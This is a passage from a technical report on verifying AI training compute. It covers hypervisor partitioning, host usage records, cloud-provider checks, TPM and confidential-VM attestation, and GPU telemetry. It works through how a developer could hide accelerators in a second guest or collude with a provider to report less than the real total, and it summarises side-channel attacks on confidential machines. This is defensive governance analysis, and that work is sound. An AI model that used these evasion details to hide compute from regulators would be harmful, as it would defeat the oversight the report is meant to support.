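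If the hypervisor assigns an accelerator to another guest, the driver omits it entirely rather than listing it as busy or unavailable. Suppose a server has eight accelerators, and the hypervisor gives six to one guest and two to another. The first guest's driver lists six devices and the second guest's lists two. Each list is accurate and complete for its guest, but neither shows that the server has eight accelerators.

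The third possibility is to divide one GPU among several guests. Monfared and colleagues name two techniques for this, Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU and SR-IOV, which makes one physical device appear as several virtual ones. In either case, the guest's driver shows a device with only part of the chip's memory. The other readings depend on the technique and the vendor's software. Monfared and colleagues warn that virtualisation obscures the low-level readings and makes it hard to attribute computation to a particular user.

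Partitions can make an estimate too high as well as too low. A meter that looks up the peak rate by model name might assign the full 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second to a guest that has half an H100, which would double the estimate of its compute. For that guest, a utilisation of 80% may mean 80% of the partition, which is 40% of the chip. A power reading for the whole chip would include the power used by every guest on it. Partitioning is uncommon in frontier training, but a developer might use it for smaller jobs, such as experiments or data generation, and some of those count towards the total.

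### Three errors and the inputs they affect

A meter in a guest can go wrong in three ways. Capacity can be missing from its inventory, work can take place outside the guest, and the time or counts it reads can be distorted. The first two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If two hidden accelerators sit idle throughout a run, the inventory is wrong but the compute total is correct. Conversely, a guest might see all eight accelerators but operate for only the first 60 days of a 90-day training run. If another guest then continues the training on the same accelerators, the inventory is right but a third of the accelerator-hours are missing.

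| Error | Inputs affected | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity missing from the inventory | Number of accelerators (N), and the average peak rate (H) if the missing ones are of a different type | None if the missing accelerators were idle. Too low if they worked on the model. |
| Work done outside the guest | Time in use (L), and utilisation (U) if guests share an accelerator. N as well, if the work ran on hidden accelerators. | Too low if the work contributed to the model. |
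| Distorted time or counts | L and U | Too low or too high. |

Each error needs different evidence to correct. A physical inventory shows how many accelerators the server contains, but not whether anyone used them. Finding work run outside the guest requires usage records for the whole server, and checking the guest's clock requires a clock that the hypervisor does not control.

### How much hidden hardware changes the total

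Hidden CPU cores matter little, as the chips' peak rates show. For example, a server might have eight H100s and two 56-core processors running at 2 GHz. A typical high-end server core can complete 64 floating-point operations per clock cycle with its ordinary arithmetic units.

- Accelerators: 8 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second
- CPU cores: 112 × 64 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per second
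- CPU share of the server's peak: about 0.2%

Hiding a quarter of the CPU cores would remove about 0.05% of the server's peak. Some recent server processors also have matrix-multiplication units that can complete 1,024 16-bit operations per core in each cycle, which would raise the CPU's theoretical share to almost 3%. In practice, the CPU spends a training run preparing data and scheduling work, so its actual contribution is much smaller than either figure.

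Hidden accelerators reduce the total in proportion to their number. In the 500-server example, suppose that on every server a meter runs in a guest with six of the eight accelerators. A second guest has the other two, which work on the same training run. If the meter uses the 40% utilisation reported by the visible chips, it gives:

- Accelerators counted: 500 × 6 = 3,000
- Training compute: 3,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP

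The true total is 1.23 × 10^25, so the reported figure is 25% too low and falls below the EU threshold of 10^25. With one accelerator hidden on each server instead of two, the reported figure would be 1.08 × 10^25, still above the threshold.

A shortfall of 25% is just outside the Commission's 30% margin, because the Commission measures the margin from the reported figure, not the true total. The true total is 33% above the reported 9.2 × 10^24, while the margin extends only to 1.20 × 10^25. The difference is too small to help a verifier who doesn't already know the true total, because uncertainty about utilisation alone can change an estimate by much more.

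The result is different if the developer calculates utilisation from the speed of the whole job. Dividing the work of 4,000 accelerators by the capacity of 3,000 gives an apparent utilisation of 53%. Multiplying this by the capacity of 3,000 accelerators gives the correct total of 1.23 × 10^25, even though the device count is wrong. Because 53% is within the normal range of 20% to 60%, a check for implausible utilisation would not reveal the 1,000 missing accelerators.

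If the job recomputes the whole forward pass, counters on the six visible chips would also show about 53%. The meter would again report 1.23 × 10^25, because the repeated operations happen to make up for the missing accelerators. A total that matches the developer's declaration is therefore not enough to show that the meter counted every accelerator.

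## When the host's own usage record is enough

The host can record hardware use that a meter inside a guest misses, because its hypervisor and management software assign the hardware to every guest on the server. Whether a verifier can rely on those records depends on who runs the host and what they would gain from underreporting usage.

### What to ask for

Five kinds of record are relevant. They come from separate systems, so a verifier can check them against one another.

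| Record | What it should contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory | The serial number, model and server of every accelerator, with dates of installation and removal | Whether anyone used the accelerator |
| Device assignment log | Which guest had each accelerator, from when until when | What the guest did with it |
| Job scheduler log | Which jobs ran on which servers, and how many accelerators each one requested | Work that someone started without the scheduler |
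| Billing records | Which customer paid for which hardware, and for how long | The operator's own use |
| Management-controller log | When each server started, stopped or restarted, with sensor readings such as temperature | Which guest or job caused the activity |

The job scheduler is the program that starts each job on free servers. A developer that rents virtual machines may run its own scheduler inside them, in which case the scheduler's log is the developer's record, not the provider's. The management controller works separately from the hypervisor, so its log can show that a server was running when the other records list it as switched off.

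In the 500-server example, a meter ran in a guest with six of each server's eight accelerators, while a second guest had the other two. For one server over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, complete host records would give these figures:

| Entry | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory | 8 | 17,280 |
| Assigned to the first guest | 6 | 12,960 |
| Assigned to the second guest | 2 | 4,320 |

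The meter's figure, 12,960 accelerator-hours, matches the host's entry for the first guest. A verifier who asked only about the guest named in the compute report would find nothing wrong. To find the gap, the verifier has to start from the inventory and ask about every guest that ran on the server. The remaining 4,320 accelerator-hours per server come to 2.16 million across the 500 servers. At 40% utilisation, that is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount missing from the reported 9.2 × 10^24.

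The same subtraction works if one guest used all eight accelerators for 60 days and a second guest then used them for 30, provided the assignment log gives start and end times. The first guest would account for 11,520 accelerator-hours and the second for 5,760.

Billing records show who paid for the second guest. If an unrelated customer paid, the developer's report may be correct. If the developer paid, it has to explain what the guest was doing, because only some kinds of work count towards the total. If nobody paid, the accelerators may have been idle, faulty or in use by the operator, and temperature or power readings can help to tell which.

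The name on the account may not be the developer's, because a developer could rent through another company. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the identity information that providers collect. They suggest borrowing from the stricter checks that banks make on high-risk customers, which can include finding out who ultimately owns or controls the company. Few customers rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, so a provider could examine each of them closely.

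Records may also be missing for part of a run. A sensible default is to count every accelerator in the inventory as working on the model throughout the missing period, unless the operator can show otherwise. If the assignment log for the 500 servers were missing, the verifier would count 4,000 accelerators instead of 3,000 and get 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. This could overstate an honest developer's compute, but it ensures that operators gain nothing by losing logs and gives developers a reason to choose an operator that keeps them.

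### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should keep records for regulators and check their customers' compute use, much as banks keep records of payments and look for suspicious ones. Providers already collect much of the data this requires to bill customers, maintain servers and detect fraud.

Keeping records takes little extra work because the provider only has to store usage data and hand it over when the law requires. Checking how a customer used its compute takes more work. For example, a customer might declare that it used a cluster to train several small models rather than one large model that it would have to report. The provider would compare the declaration with actual usage and flag any inconsistency for investigation. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to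 suspect a violation, which would keep most customers' data private.

In the simplest check, the provider puts its billing data into the hardware formula. If it assumes 100% utilisation, the result is the maximum compute the customer could have used on the hardware it rented.

For the 500 servers, this maximum is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days at the 16-bit rate, or 6.2 × 10^25 at the 8-bit rate. Both figures are below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, so an independent provider's bill is enough to show that 90 days on this cluster could not reach it. The bill is not enough to show whether the run exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25, because that depends on utilisation.

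To answer the EU question, the provider needs measurements from the hardware, such as how busy each accelerator was. Heim and colleagues report that some providers already collect these. Records of the internal network can also help, because they show which servers could exchange data and so could have worked on the same job.

Such measurements may also indicate what kind of work a guest was doing. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly test such software on jobs they have run themselves, on only a few hardware configurations, so it may do worse in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

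According to Heim and colleagues, no major provider has published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and billing usage. A verifier who relies on the bills should therefore examine how the billing system gets its figures. If it counts the hours a server is rented, for instance, the total may include time when the accelerators were idle.

The inventory also needs an outside check, because the subtraction starts from it. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks and a chip registry where companies would have to report sales and transfers of the most advanced AI chips. Executive Order 14110, while it was in force, similarly required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast internal links that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

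That threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate. The 60,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would fall below it at that rate. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure would have missed some clusters capable of frontier training.

### When a provider is independent enough

Heim and colleagues' scheme does not strictly require a compute provider to be independent of the developer it reports on. It covers companies that use only their own data centres, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. But Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with a shared interest in rapid AI progress have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. For such cases, they want more outside scrutiny and, in the longer term, rules that ensure "sufficient independence". Regulators could enforce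 these rules through operating licences or access to advanced chips, and could use competition law to limit the closest partnerships.

How much independence is enough is a matter of judgement, but a useful test is whether someone would lose money if the record were wrong. An independent provider has no reason to bill for too few hours, and its customer has reason to object to a bill for too many, so an invoice that both accepted is good evidence of the hours. The test fails if the provider owns a large share of the developer, because it might gain more from helping the developer avoid regulation than it would lose on the bill.

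### The same log from a developer

A developer that owns its cluster can produce all five kinds of record, using the same software as a cloud provider. The files may look identical to the provider's, but they are weaker evidence because they are self-reported, like the training total they are supposed to support. The developer controls every system that wrote them, no customer or supplier has a second copy, and nobody loses money if the recorded hours are too low.

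The host's usage record is still worth requesting, because it commits the developer to details that a verifier can check elsewhere. An inspector can compare serial numbers with the chips in the racks, and the chipmaker can confirm how many it delivered. A false record also has to be consistent across several systems, and the engineers who run them may notice the falsification. Signed evidence that the record came from unmodified software would strengthen it.

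A developer that rents whole servers controls the assignment log, but the provider still has the inventory and the bill. If the developer rented the 500 servers and divided each into two guests, the provider's bill would still show 500 servers with eight accelerators each for 90 days. Comparing the bill with the developer's report would reveal that the report covers only six of the eight accelerators in each server, even without records from the developer's hypervisor. The developer would still have to account for the other two, because the bill would not show what each guest did.

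### Accounting that does not trust the hypervisor

Computer scientists have looked for ways to measure a guest's use of a server even when an attacker controls the hypervisor, mostly to help cloud customers check that they were getting what they paid for. A verifier of training compute instead wants to know whether the server did more work than the operator declared.

*Hardware-Assisted Secure Resource Accounting under a Vulnerable Hypervisor* (Jin, Seol and colleagues, 2015) uses system management mode, a protected mode of x86 processors that chipmakers designed for maintenance and for emergencies such as overheating. When the processor enters this mode, it suspends the hypervisor and every guest and runs a small program from memory that no other software can reach. The main board's firmware loads the program there before the hypervisor starts.

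In one design, a separate machine sends the server a signal at random intervals. All the cores stop, a program records which guest was running on each one, and the cores continue. A guest's share of the samples is an estimate of its share of the processor time, so a guest that was running in 9,000 of 10,000 samples used about 90% of that time.

Random intervals prevent the hypervisor from predicting the next sample. In *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Attacks in Cloud Computing*, Zhou, Goel and colleagues (2011) found that a hypervisor's periodic sampling could miss CPU use. The problem affected Amazon's cloud, and Amazon fixed it.

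The number of samples needed follows from a standard formula:

n ≥ (z × s / d)²

Here n is the number of samples, d is the acceptable error in either direction, and s is the standard deviation of the samples. z depends on the desired confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. For a guest that runs 90% of the time, s is 0.3, so keeping the error within half a percentage point either way requires about 13,800 samples. Jin and colleagues estimate from a simulation that they need about 16,000, which takes 16 minutes at an average of one sample every 60 milliseconds. At that rate, a 90-day run would produce about 130 million samples, enough to make random error negligible.

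They tested the system on a six-core AMD server, with a hypervisor that took 5% or 10% of a guest's processor time. The estimates were within 1% of the true figure for every program they ran. Their abstract gives a slowdown of 0.1% to 0.5%, but their detailed results show up to 2% at the 60-millisecond interval. Sampling every 3 milliseconds slowed some programs by 7% or 8%, partly because the processor has to empty its fast internal memory each time it enters the protected mode.

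If a guest used less than its full share of a core, the samples do not show whether the hypervisor took the time away or the guest was waiting for data. This limitation also affects compute reports. The samples could still help reveal undeclared work, because a core that was often running something else would stand out.

*Scotch*, by Leach, Zhang and Weimer, uses the same protected mode but avoids sampling. Its program runs every time the hypervisor switches between guests or a device such as a disk interrupts the processor. The program records which guest will run next and how much time has passed since the last switch, then passes control directly to that guest so that the hypervisor cannot substitute another. It stores the results in an enclave, an area of encrypted memory that the hypervisor cannot read, where the customer can retrieve them.

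In Leach and colleagues' test, two guests shared a core while a modified hypervisor gave one of them more and more of the time. At the most extreme setting, the favoured guest received 1.39 times as much time as the other, and Scotch measured 1.41. Across all the settings, its measurements were within about 2% of the true ratio. Each measurement took roughly a microsecond, which made switching between guests about 14% slower. But a guest normally runs for 30 milliseconds between switches, so they calculate a total slowdown of 0.0033% for heavy computation.

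That slowdown is an estimate, not a measurement of whole programs. Leach and colleagues tested Scotch only against unfair scheduling, though they argue that it would still work if an attacker had completely taken over the hypervisor. They acknowledge that such an attacker could interfere with the processor's clock, and suggest getting the time from a trusted outside server.

Both systems still rely on the main board's firmware, which loads the measuring program. Jin and colleagues also assume that the cloud provider is honest as a company, and seek protection mainly from outside attackers and individual administrators. That is reasonable for an independent provider. But if the developer owns the cluster, it chooses the firmware, so the verifier would first need proof of which firmware the server was running.

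*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) measures much shorter jobs. It is designed for cloud services that charge for small programs, some of which finish in under a second. Each program runs in an enclave, and the second instruction stream on the same core times it. The timer counts fixed periods and pauses whenever the program is interrupted, and the enclave signs the final count. In tests, the count rose in proportion to the size of the task, although very short counting periods made it too low. Measuring and signing added 5.3% to 6.3% to the running time of five benchmark programs, and the timer also occupied the second instruction stream.

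The S-FaaS timer can undercount time when it is interrupted but cannot overcount it, so the signed figure is always a minimum. This suits billing, where the customer wants protection from overcharging. An operator hiding a training run would want the figure to be too low, and a minimum does not protect the verifier against that.

With the per-guest counters that Clark and colleagues propose, the processor would take the measurements itself and could also scale them to make them comparable. But in the versions where the hypervisor saves and restores the counts, the verifier would still have to trust the hypervisor.

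### What is missing for accelerators

The three systems that researchers built measure CPUs, which do very little of a training run's arithmetic. Clark and colleagues list GPUs among the resources a provider might monitor, but the counters they describe are mainly for processor cores, shared memory and the connections between components. Scotch also counts how often devices interrupt the processor on behalf of each guest. For an accelerator, this count might show that a guest was using it, but not how much arithmetic the accelerator did.

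Large training jobs normally have whole accelerators to themselves, so the verifier mainly needs to know which guest had each one. According to Jin and colleagues, system management mode gives a program access to a server's devices as well as its memory. A program like theirs could perhaps compare the accelerators on the server with the assignment log, without relying on the hypervisor for the list. Neither they nor Leach and colleagues tried this. Even if it worked, it would confirm only the number of accelerators and the hours, and the verifier would still have to measure utilisation separately.

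## What firmware checks and attestation can prove

A developer's host records are better evidence if the verifier can check that unmodified software wrote them, and attestation is one way to check. The machine uses a key held in hardware to sign a statement of which firmware, software and settings it started with, and the verifier compares that statement with what it expected.

Attestation can show which software and settings produced a reading. It does not count operations, and it provides no information about a machine unless someone requests a report from it.

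### Attesting a host

Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and records hashes of what the server runs as it starts. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes this process. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash.

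1. The TPM holds a private signing key that normally never leaves it. A certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM.
2. When the server powers up, a small piece of built-in code runs first. It calculates the hash of the next piece of firmware, records it in the TPM and only then starts that firmware.
3. Each stage does the same for the next, from the firmware to the boot loader to the hypervisor.
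4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The TPM signs the recorded hashes together with this number, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes that approved versions of the software produce.

Software cannot overwrite a hash in the TPM. It can only add another, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

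new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

A modified hypervisor therefore cannot erase the evidence of its own modification, because the boot loader recorded its hash before it ran.

The verifier has to trust the built-in code that runs first, because nothing measures it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) recommends keeping this code as small and simple as possible. It also distinguishes attestation from secure boot, which stops a device from starting software that lacks an approved signature. Secure boot needs only a public key on the device, so on its own it cannot prove anything to an outsider. Attestation needs a private key, and anyone who obtains it can forge reports.

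The hashes describe the software as it was when it started. If someone takes over the hypervisor through a flaw on day 30 of a 90-day run, the recorded hashes stay the same.

The most useful hashes for a compute report are those of the hypervisor and the host management software, which assign the accelerators and write the usage log. A verifier who has examined the software versions those hashes identify has more reason to trust the log. The TPM's report does not include accelerator-hours or a count of operations.

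### Attesting a confidential virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine can provide a report on itself whose accuracy doesn't depend on the hypervisor. Under AMD's firmware specification for SEV-SNP, its technology for such machines, a security processor inside the main chip produces the report. The hypervisor still chooses what to load into the guest's memory at launch, but it must load it through the security processor, which hashes all of it.

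A running guest can request a report at any time. It supplies 64 bytes of its own data, which can include the verifier's random number. The security processor adds the launch hash and other details, and signs the result with a key derived from secrets unique to that chip. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the launch hash with a reference value.

These are the fields most relevant to compute metering in the January 2025 version of the specification:

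| Field | What it contains | Use for a compute report |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Hash of what the hypervisor loaded into the guest at launch | Identifies the starting software, possibly including a metering program |
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by the guest | Shows that the report is new, and can link a meter's signing key to the guest |
| Chip identifier | A number unique to the processor | Matches the report to the physical inventory |
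| Guest policy | Whether the host may debug or migrate the guest, and whether the guest must stay on one processor | Shows whether the host could have read the guest's memory through debugging |
| Platform information | Whether cores run two instruction streams, and whether the CPU's power reporting is off | Helps to interpret virtual core counts and missing power data |
| Firmware versions | Versions at launch and at the time of the report | Shows whether the operator installed known security fixes |

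The report has no field for the number of cores or accelerators the guest has, or for other guests or devices on the server. The launch measurement may depend on the number of virtual cores, since it covers data that the hypervisor prepares for the guest. But a verifier could learn the number from the measurement only by recalculating the hash for each possible configuration until one matched.

AMD's firmware checks the processor details that the hypervisor gives the guest through the CPUID instruction, and replaces any values that would make the guest insecure. A hypervisor can show a guest only 48 of a server's 112 cores without making the guest insecure, so those values would presumably pass the check.

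The specification also describes a feature of some processors called Secure TSC, in which the firmware keeps the frequency and offset of the guest's time stamp counter in memory that the hypervisor cannot write to. This should prevent the hypervisor from slowing the guest's clock during a run, although the attestation report has no field for these settings.

The host keeps some control over the reports. It can turn signing off, which leaves only zeros in the signature field, and a verifier should treat such a report as missing. It can also make guests use a key that AMD issues to each cloud provider instead of the chip's own key. Eisoldt and colleagues associate the chip's own key with the chip identifier and the provider's key with a provider identifier. A report signed with the provider's key may therefore show that a processor belongs to AWS, for example, without showing which processor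 it is.

Newer firmware lets the host request a guest's report directly, so the host can easily collect reports from every confidential guest on a server. However, the field for the guest's data contains only zeros in these reports, which leaves nowhere to put the verifier's random number. The host also decides which reports to hand over. The January 2025 specification describes version 3 of AMD's reports, but software on pkg.go.dev for reading them supports versions up to 5, so a verifier should check which fields its version includes.

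Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). According to Eisoldt and colleagues, a signed Intel module records the guest's initial configuration and firmware before launch. Four more registers can then record firmware settings, the operating system, start-up options and later events such as the start of a program. The guest adds 64 bytes of its own data to the report, and a separate protected program signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The report contents that Eisoldt and colleagues list do not include a count of cores or accelerators, or any description of the rest of the server.

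A single report from either vendor covers only the moment it is produced, so a verifier who requests one only at the start learns little about the following 90 days. Suppose one guest uses all eight accelerators for 60 days, and then another guest takes over. With daily requests, the verifier would see that the first guest stopped responding after day 60, but not who used the accelerators next.

### Attesting an accelerator

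Some recent Nvidia accelerators can also sign reports about themselves. Intel's Trust Authority service checks these reports together with one from a TDX guest (Intel, 2026). The service supports the H100 and the newer B200, and a single request can cover up to eight accelerators, the usual number in a server.

A program in the guest receives a random number and asks the Nvidia driver for evidence from each accelerator. It sends the evidence to Intel with the guest's own report. Intel checks the guest's report and forwards the accelerator evidence to Nvidia, which compares it with reference values it calls "golden measurements". Intel then returns a signed result covering the guest and all the accelerators.

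For each accelerator, Intel's sample result includes:

- the chip model and a unique identifier
- the versions of the driver and of the accelerator's firmware
- whether secure boot was on and debugging was off
- whether the signature, the certificates and the random number were valid

The sample contains no utilisation figure, running time or operation count, so an accelerator that trained a model for 90 days would produce the same kind of result as one that sat idle.

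Counting the unique identifiers shows how many accelerators responded. This is better evidence than an ordinary device list, because the hypervisor cannot fake an accelerator that signs with a genuine Nvidia key. But the count is only a minimum. Intel's software collects evidence from all the supported accelerators "on the system", which for a guest means those the hypervisor has assigned to it. If the guest has six of the server's eight accelerators, the result contains six entries and an overall pass.

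The check also depends on Nvidia's service. If that service is slow or offline, Intel returns an error instead of a result. Running the check locally still requires Nvidia's reference values and certificate data. A report can therefore be missing for an innocent reason, and the verifier should decide in advance how to treat missing reports. It could count the accelerators as working on the model until the next valid report, as it would when host logs are missing.

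*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check the code running on Nvidia's older A100, which has no attestation hardware. A trusted program on the CPU sends the accelerator random numbers, and the accelerator uses all its processors to calculate a checksum of the code it is running. Altered code would produce the wrong checksum or take noticeably longer. The trusted program must already know the accelerator's exact model, number of cores and clock speed, because these determine how long the calculation should take. Ivanov and colleagues expect the machine's owner or a trusted cloud provider to supply this information, but a verifier cannot rely on the owner when the owner is the company under investigation.

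The differences between the reports matter less for metering than what they all leave out:

| Report | Number of cores or accelerators | Devices not assigned to the guest | Amount of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host, from a TPM | No count, but identifies the software that assigns them | No | No |
| AMD confidential guest | No | No | No |
| Intel confidential guest | No | No | No |
| Nvidia accelerators | One entry for each accelerator that answers | No | No |

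### What an attested meter would add

Attestation is more useful for metering if the software it identifies is itself a meter. The metering program would run in a confidential guest, read the accelerators' counters through an attested driver, and sign its totals. Before the training run, it would create a signing key and put a hash of the public key in the guest's attestation report. AMD's report has a 64-byte field for such data, which fits a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte random number from the verifier.

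The verifier could then check that a known program on a genuine processor signed each total. The hypervisor, or anyone who handled the file afterwards, could withhold a total but could not change it without invalidating the signature. The developer could not replace the meter with a modified version, as long as the launch measurement covers the meter and the operating system beneath it.

TRACE is an open specification for hardware-attested records of which software an AI agent ran, which tools it used and which policies applied. The company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, among others, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation has taken over its governance. TRACE does not measure compute, but a record of training compute could use the same kind of signed statement.

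An attested meter would not detect accelerators that the hypervisor had assigned elsewhere. In the 500-server example, a meter in the guest with six accelerators would sign a total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The signature would be valid, and the total would be correct for that guest but would omit the second guest's work.

Meters in both guests would close the gap, but only if the verifier knew that the second guest existed. Attesting the host would help here. If the verifier had examined a hypervisor that logs every device assignment, and the TPM showed that the server was running that version, the log should include both guests. The hypervisor could also refuse to start any guest without an approved meter. The verifier would then have to ask the same of every server:

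| What the verifier attests | Accelerators counted | Total at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| A meter in the first guest on each of the 500 servers | 3,000 | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Meters in both guests on each of the 500 servers | 4,000 | 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Host software on all 500 servers | 4,000 | 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Host software on 400 of the 500 servers | 3,200 | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

In the last case, every signature is valid and every log is complete, but the reported total is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP because nobody requested reports from the other 100 servers. To put an upper bound on the developer's compute, the verifier needs a list of servers and accelerators from another source, such as the chipmaker's delivery records. It can then look for accelerators on the list that never produced a report.

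### Confidential virtual machines in public clouds

An attested meter also depends on how cloud providers set up attestation. Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services from Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google in 2025 and found that none let a customer check everything inside the protected environment while trusting only the chip vendor.

| Service | What the hashes cover | Can an outsider reproduce them? | Can the guest get a fresh report? |
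|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machines (AMD) | Microsoft's start-up software | No | No, only a stored copy |
| Azure containers (AMD) | Microsoft's operating system, plus the customer's rules for what may run | Not Microsoft's part | Yes |
| AWS virtual machines (AMD) | The guest's firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Google virtual machines (AMD) | The guest's firmware | No | Yes |
| Google virtual machines (Intel) | The guest's firmware, operating system and application | Not the firmware | Yes |

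A hash is only informative if the verifier knows what software it was computed from. When the source code is public, the verifier can read it, build the software and check that the hashes match. Azure and Google kept their guest firmware closed-source. Google's customers could only compare the hash with a reference value from Google, which would confirm that they had the version Google approved but wouldn't show what that version did.

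AWS had published its firmware, but its hash left out the operating system and everything above it. A metering program in an AWS virtual machine would therefore not appear in the report, and the verifier could not tell an approved meter from an altered one. A closed AWS tool also modified the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer could not retrieve the modified image. Google's Intel service did record the operating system and application, but closed firmware made those records.

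On Azure's virtual machines, a Microsoft software layer beneath the guest's operating system requested the hardware report at start-up and stored a copy. A guest that asked for a report received this copy, which did not contain the verifier's random number. Microsoft's checking service could add a new random number to its own signed response, but this showed only that the response was new. Microsoft was developing an open-source version of the layer, which would let outsiders examine the code but would not by itself make the reports fresh.

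Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that these services contradict the purpose of confidential computing, because customers still have to trust the provider. They suggest that legal obligations and operating constraints may partly explain this. Some customers, such as companies that combine their data, mainly want protection from one another and are content to treat the provider as neutral.

A compute verifier may accept that too if the provider is independent of the developer. The problem is more serious when the provider is also the developer. If Google trained a model on its own cloud, for example, the verifier would compare hashes of Google's closed firmware with reference values from Google. An outside laboratory could examine the source code under a confidentiality agreement and publish its own reference values.

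### Privacy and performance counters

Training in a confidential virtual machine can protect a developer's code and model from people with access to the host, but it can also remove measurements that a provider would otherwise use to check the developer's report.

Performance counters, for example, can reveal secrets to a hostile host that reads them at very short intervals, because how often a program takes a particular branch, or how long a division takes, can depend on the data it is processing. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attacks on AMD's confidential machines, one of which recovered an RSA encryption key in about seven minutes.

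Chipmakers have responded by restricting the counters. According to Weissteiner and colleagues, Intel prevents the host from seeing any counter activity from a TDX guest, and AMD plans to do the same. Customers can also require AMD's processors to turn off power reporting while their guest runs. The host loses useful information in each case, although a meter on the server's power cable would still measure its power use.

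TEEcorrelate proposes giving the host approximate counts instead of none. The processor would keep the exact counts in protected memory until the guest had executed a set number of instructions, such as one million. It would then release the total with a small random error. The host could not tell when in that period an event occurred, or exactly how many occurred.

With the recommended settings, a reported count is always within 1,024 of the true one, however long the guest runs. A core that executes two billion instructions per second would execute about 1.6 × 10^16 in 90 days, so an error of 1,024 would be negligible. Weissteiner and colleagues calculate that the same error would increase the time an attacker needs to recover the RSA key from seven minutes to more than two years.

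Weissteiner and colleagues estimate an overall slowdown of at most 0.09%, which they calculated instead of measuring on a working chip. Switching between guest and host would take about 16% longer when the processor released new counts, but with the recommended settings it would release them no more than once every million instructions. The host and guest would agree on the settings before launch, and the attestation report would include them, so a verifier could see how far the counts might be off. But the design requires changes to the processor and covers only CPU counters.

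The principle should still apply to accelerators. A compute report needs totals over days or weeks, while these attacks depend on small changes over very short periods. An attested meter inside the guest could read detailed counters and release only a daily total, so the host would not need access to the counters. The developer would have to accept the meter in its guest, and the verifier would have to be satisfied that the counters were accurate.

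### Who has physical access

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the current protections, and vendors' guarantees do not cover such attacks. This matters little for a tenant in an independent provider's data centre, who cannot touch the machines. An operator that owns the machines, however, has physical access for as long as it keeps them, usually with no outsider present.

A valid signature from an owned cluster is therefore weaker evidence than one from a rented cluster. Ruiloba Portilla notes that manufacturers cannot patch hardware flaws once they have made the chip, so the verifier cannot rely on software updates to fix this weakness. For an owned cluster, the verifier would also need some control over who can reach the servers, for example through tamper-evident seals, cameras and unannounced inspections, or an outside company that runs the building. Without such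 control, it should rely on attestation to catch mistakes and casual tampering, but not a determined operator.

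## Counters inside the accelerator and proposals for tamper-resistant metering

An attested meter in a guest would still read the accelerator's own counters. Data-centre GPUs already record much of what a verifier would want to know, but chipmakers designed these records for engineers who trust the machine. Several proposals would add hardware to protect the counts from tampering by the machine's operator.

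### What an accelerator records

On Nvidia's chips, programs read the telemetry through a library called NVML, which gets it from the driver. The basic readings cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, clock speeds, and traffic to and from the CPU. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation supplies these readings and that collecting them does not slow the job down.

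GPM, a newer part of the library, gives more detail on the H100 and later chips. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues tested it at RWTH Aachen University (*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, 2026). Many of its readings cover the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that run kernels. An H100 has 132 SMs, each with tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices.

| Reading | What it measures | Use for a compute report |
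|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of the time in which at least one kernel was running | Shows that the chip was in use |
| SM utilisation | How busy the 132 SMs were on average | Shows how much of the chip was in use |
| Tensor activity, by number format | How busy the tensor cores were | Comes closest to a count of training FLOP |
| Instruction mix | How much ordinary arithmetic the chip did in each format | Covers the small remainder |
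| Link traffic | Data sent to and from other accelerators and the CPU | Suggests which chips worked together |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second | Needed to convert activity into FLOP |
| Energy | Running total of electricity used | Offers a rough check on the other readings |

To measure a period with GPM, a program takes one sample at the start and another at the end, and the library compares them to return an average for each metric. The counters run continuously, so the averages include short bursts of work between the samples. Samples must be at least a tenth of a second apart, which is not a problem for a report that covers months. But the program cannot retrieve the raw counts directly, only percentages calculated by Nvidia's software, so a verifier cannot redo the calculation.

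### Why "GPU utilisation" is not a FLOP count

GPU utilisation measures the share of time that a kernel is running. A kernel that runs continuously raises it to 100%, whether it occupies one of the 132 SMs or all of them. The utilisation in the hardware formula, by contrast, is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that a run achieves.

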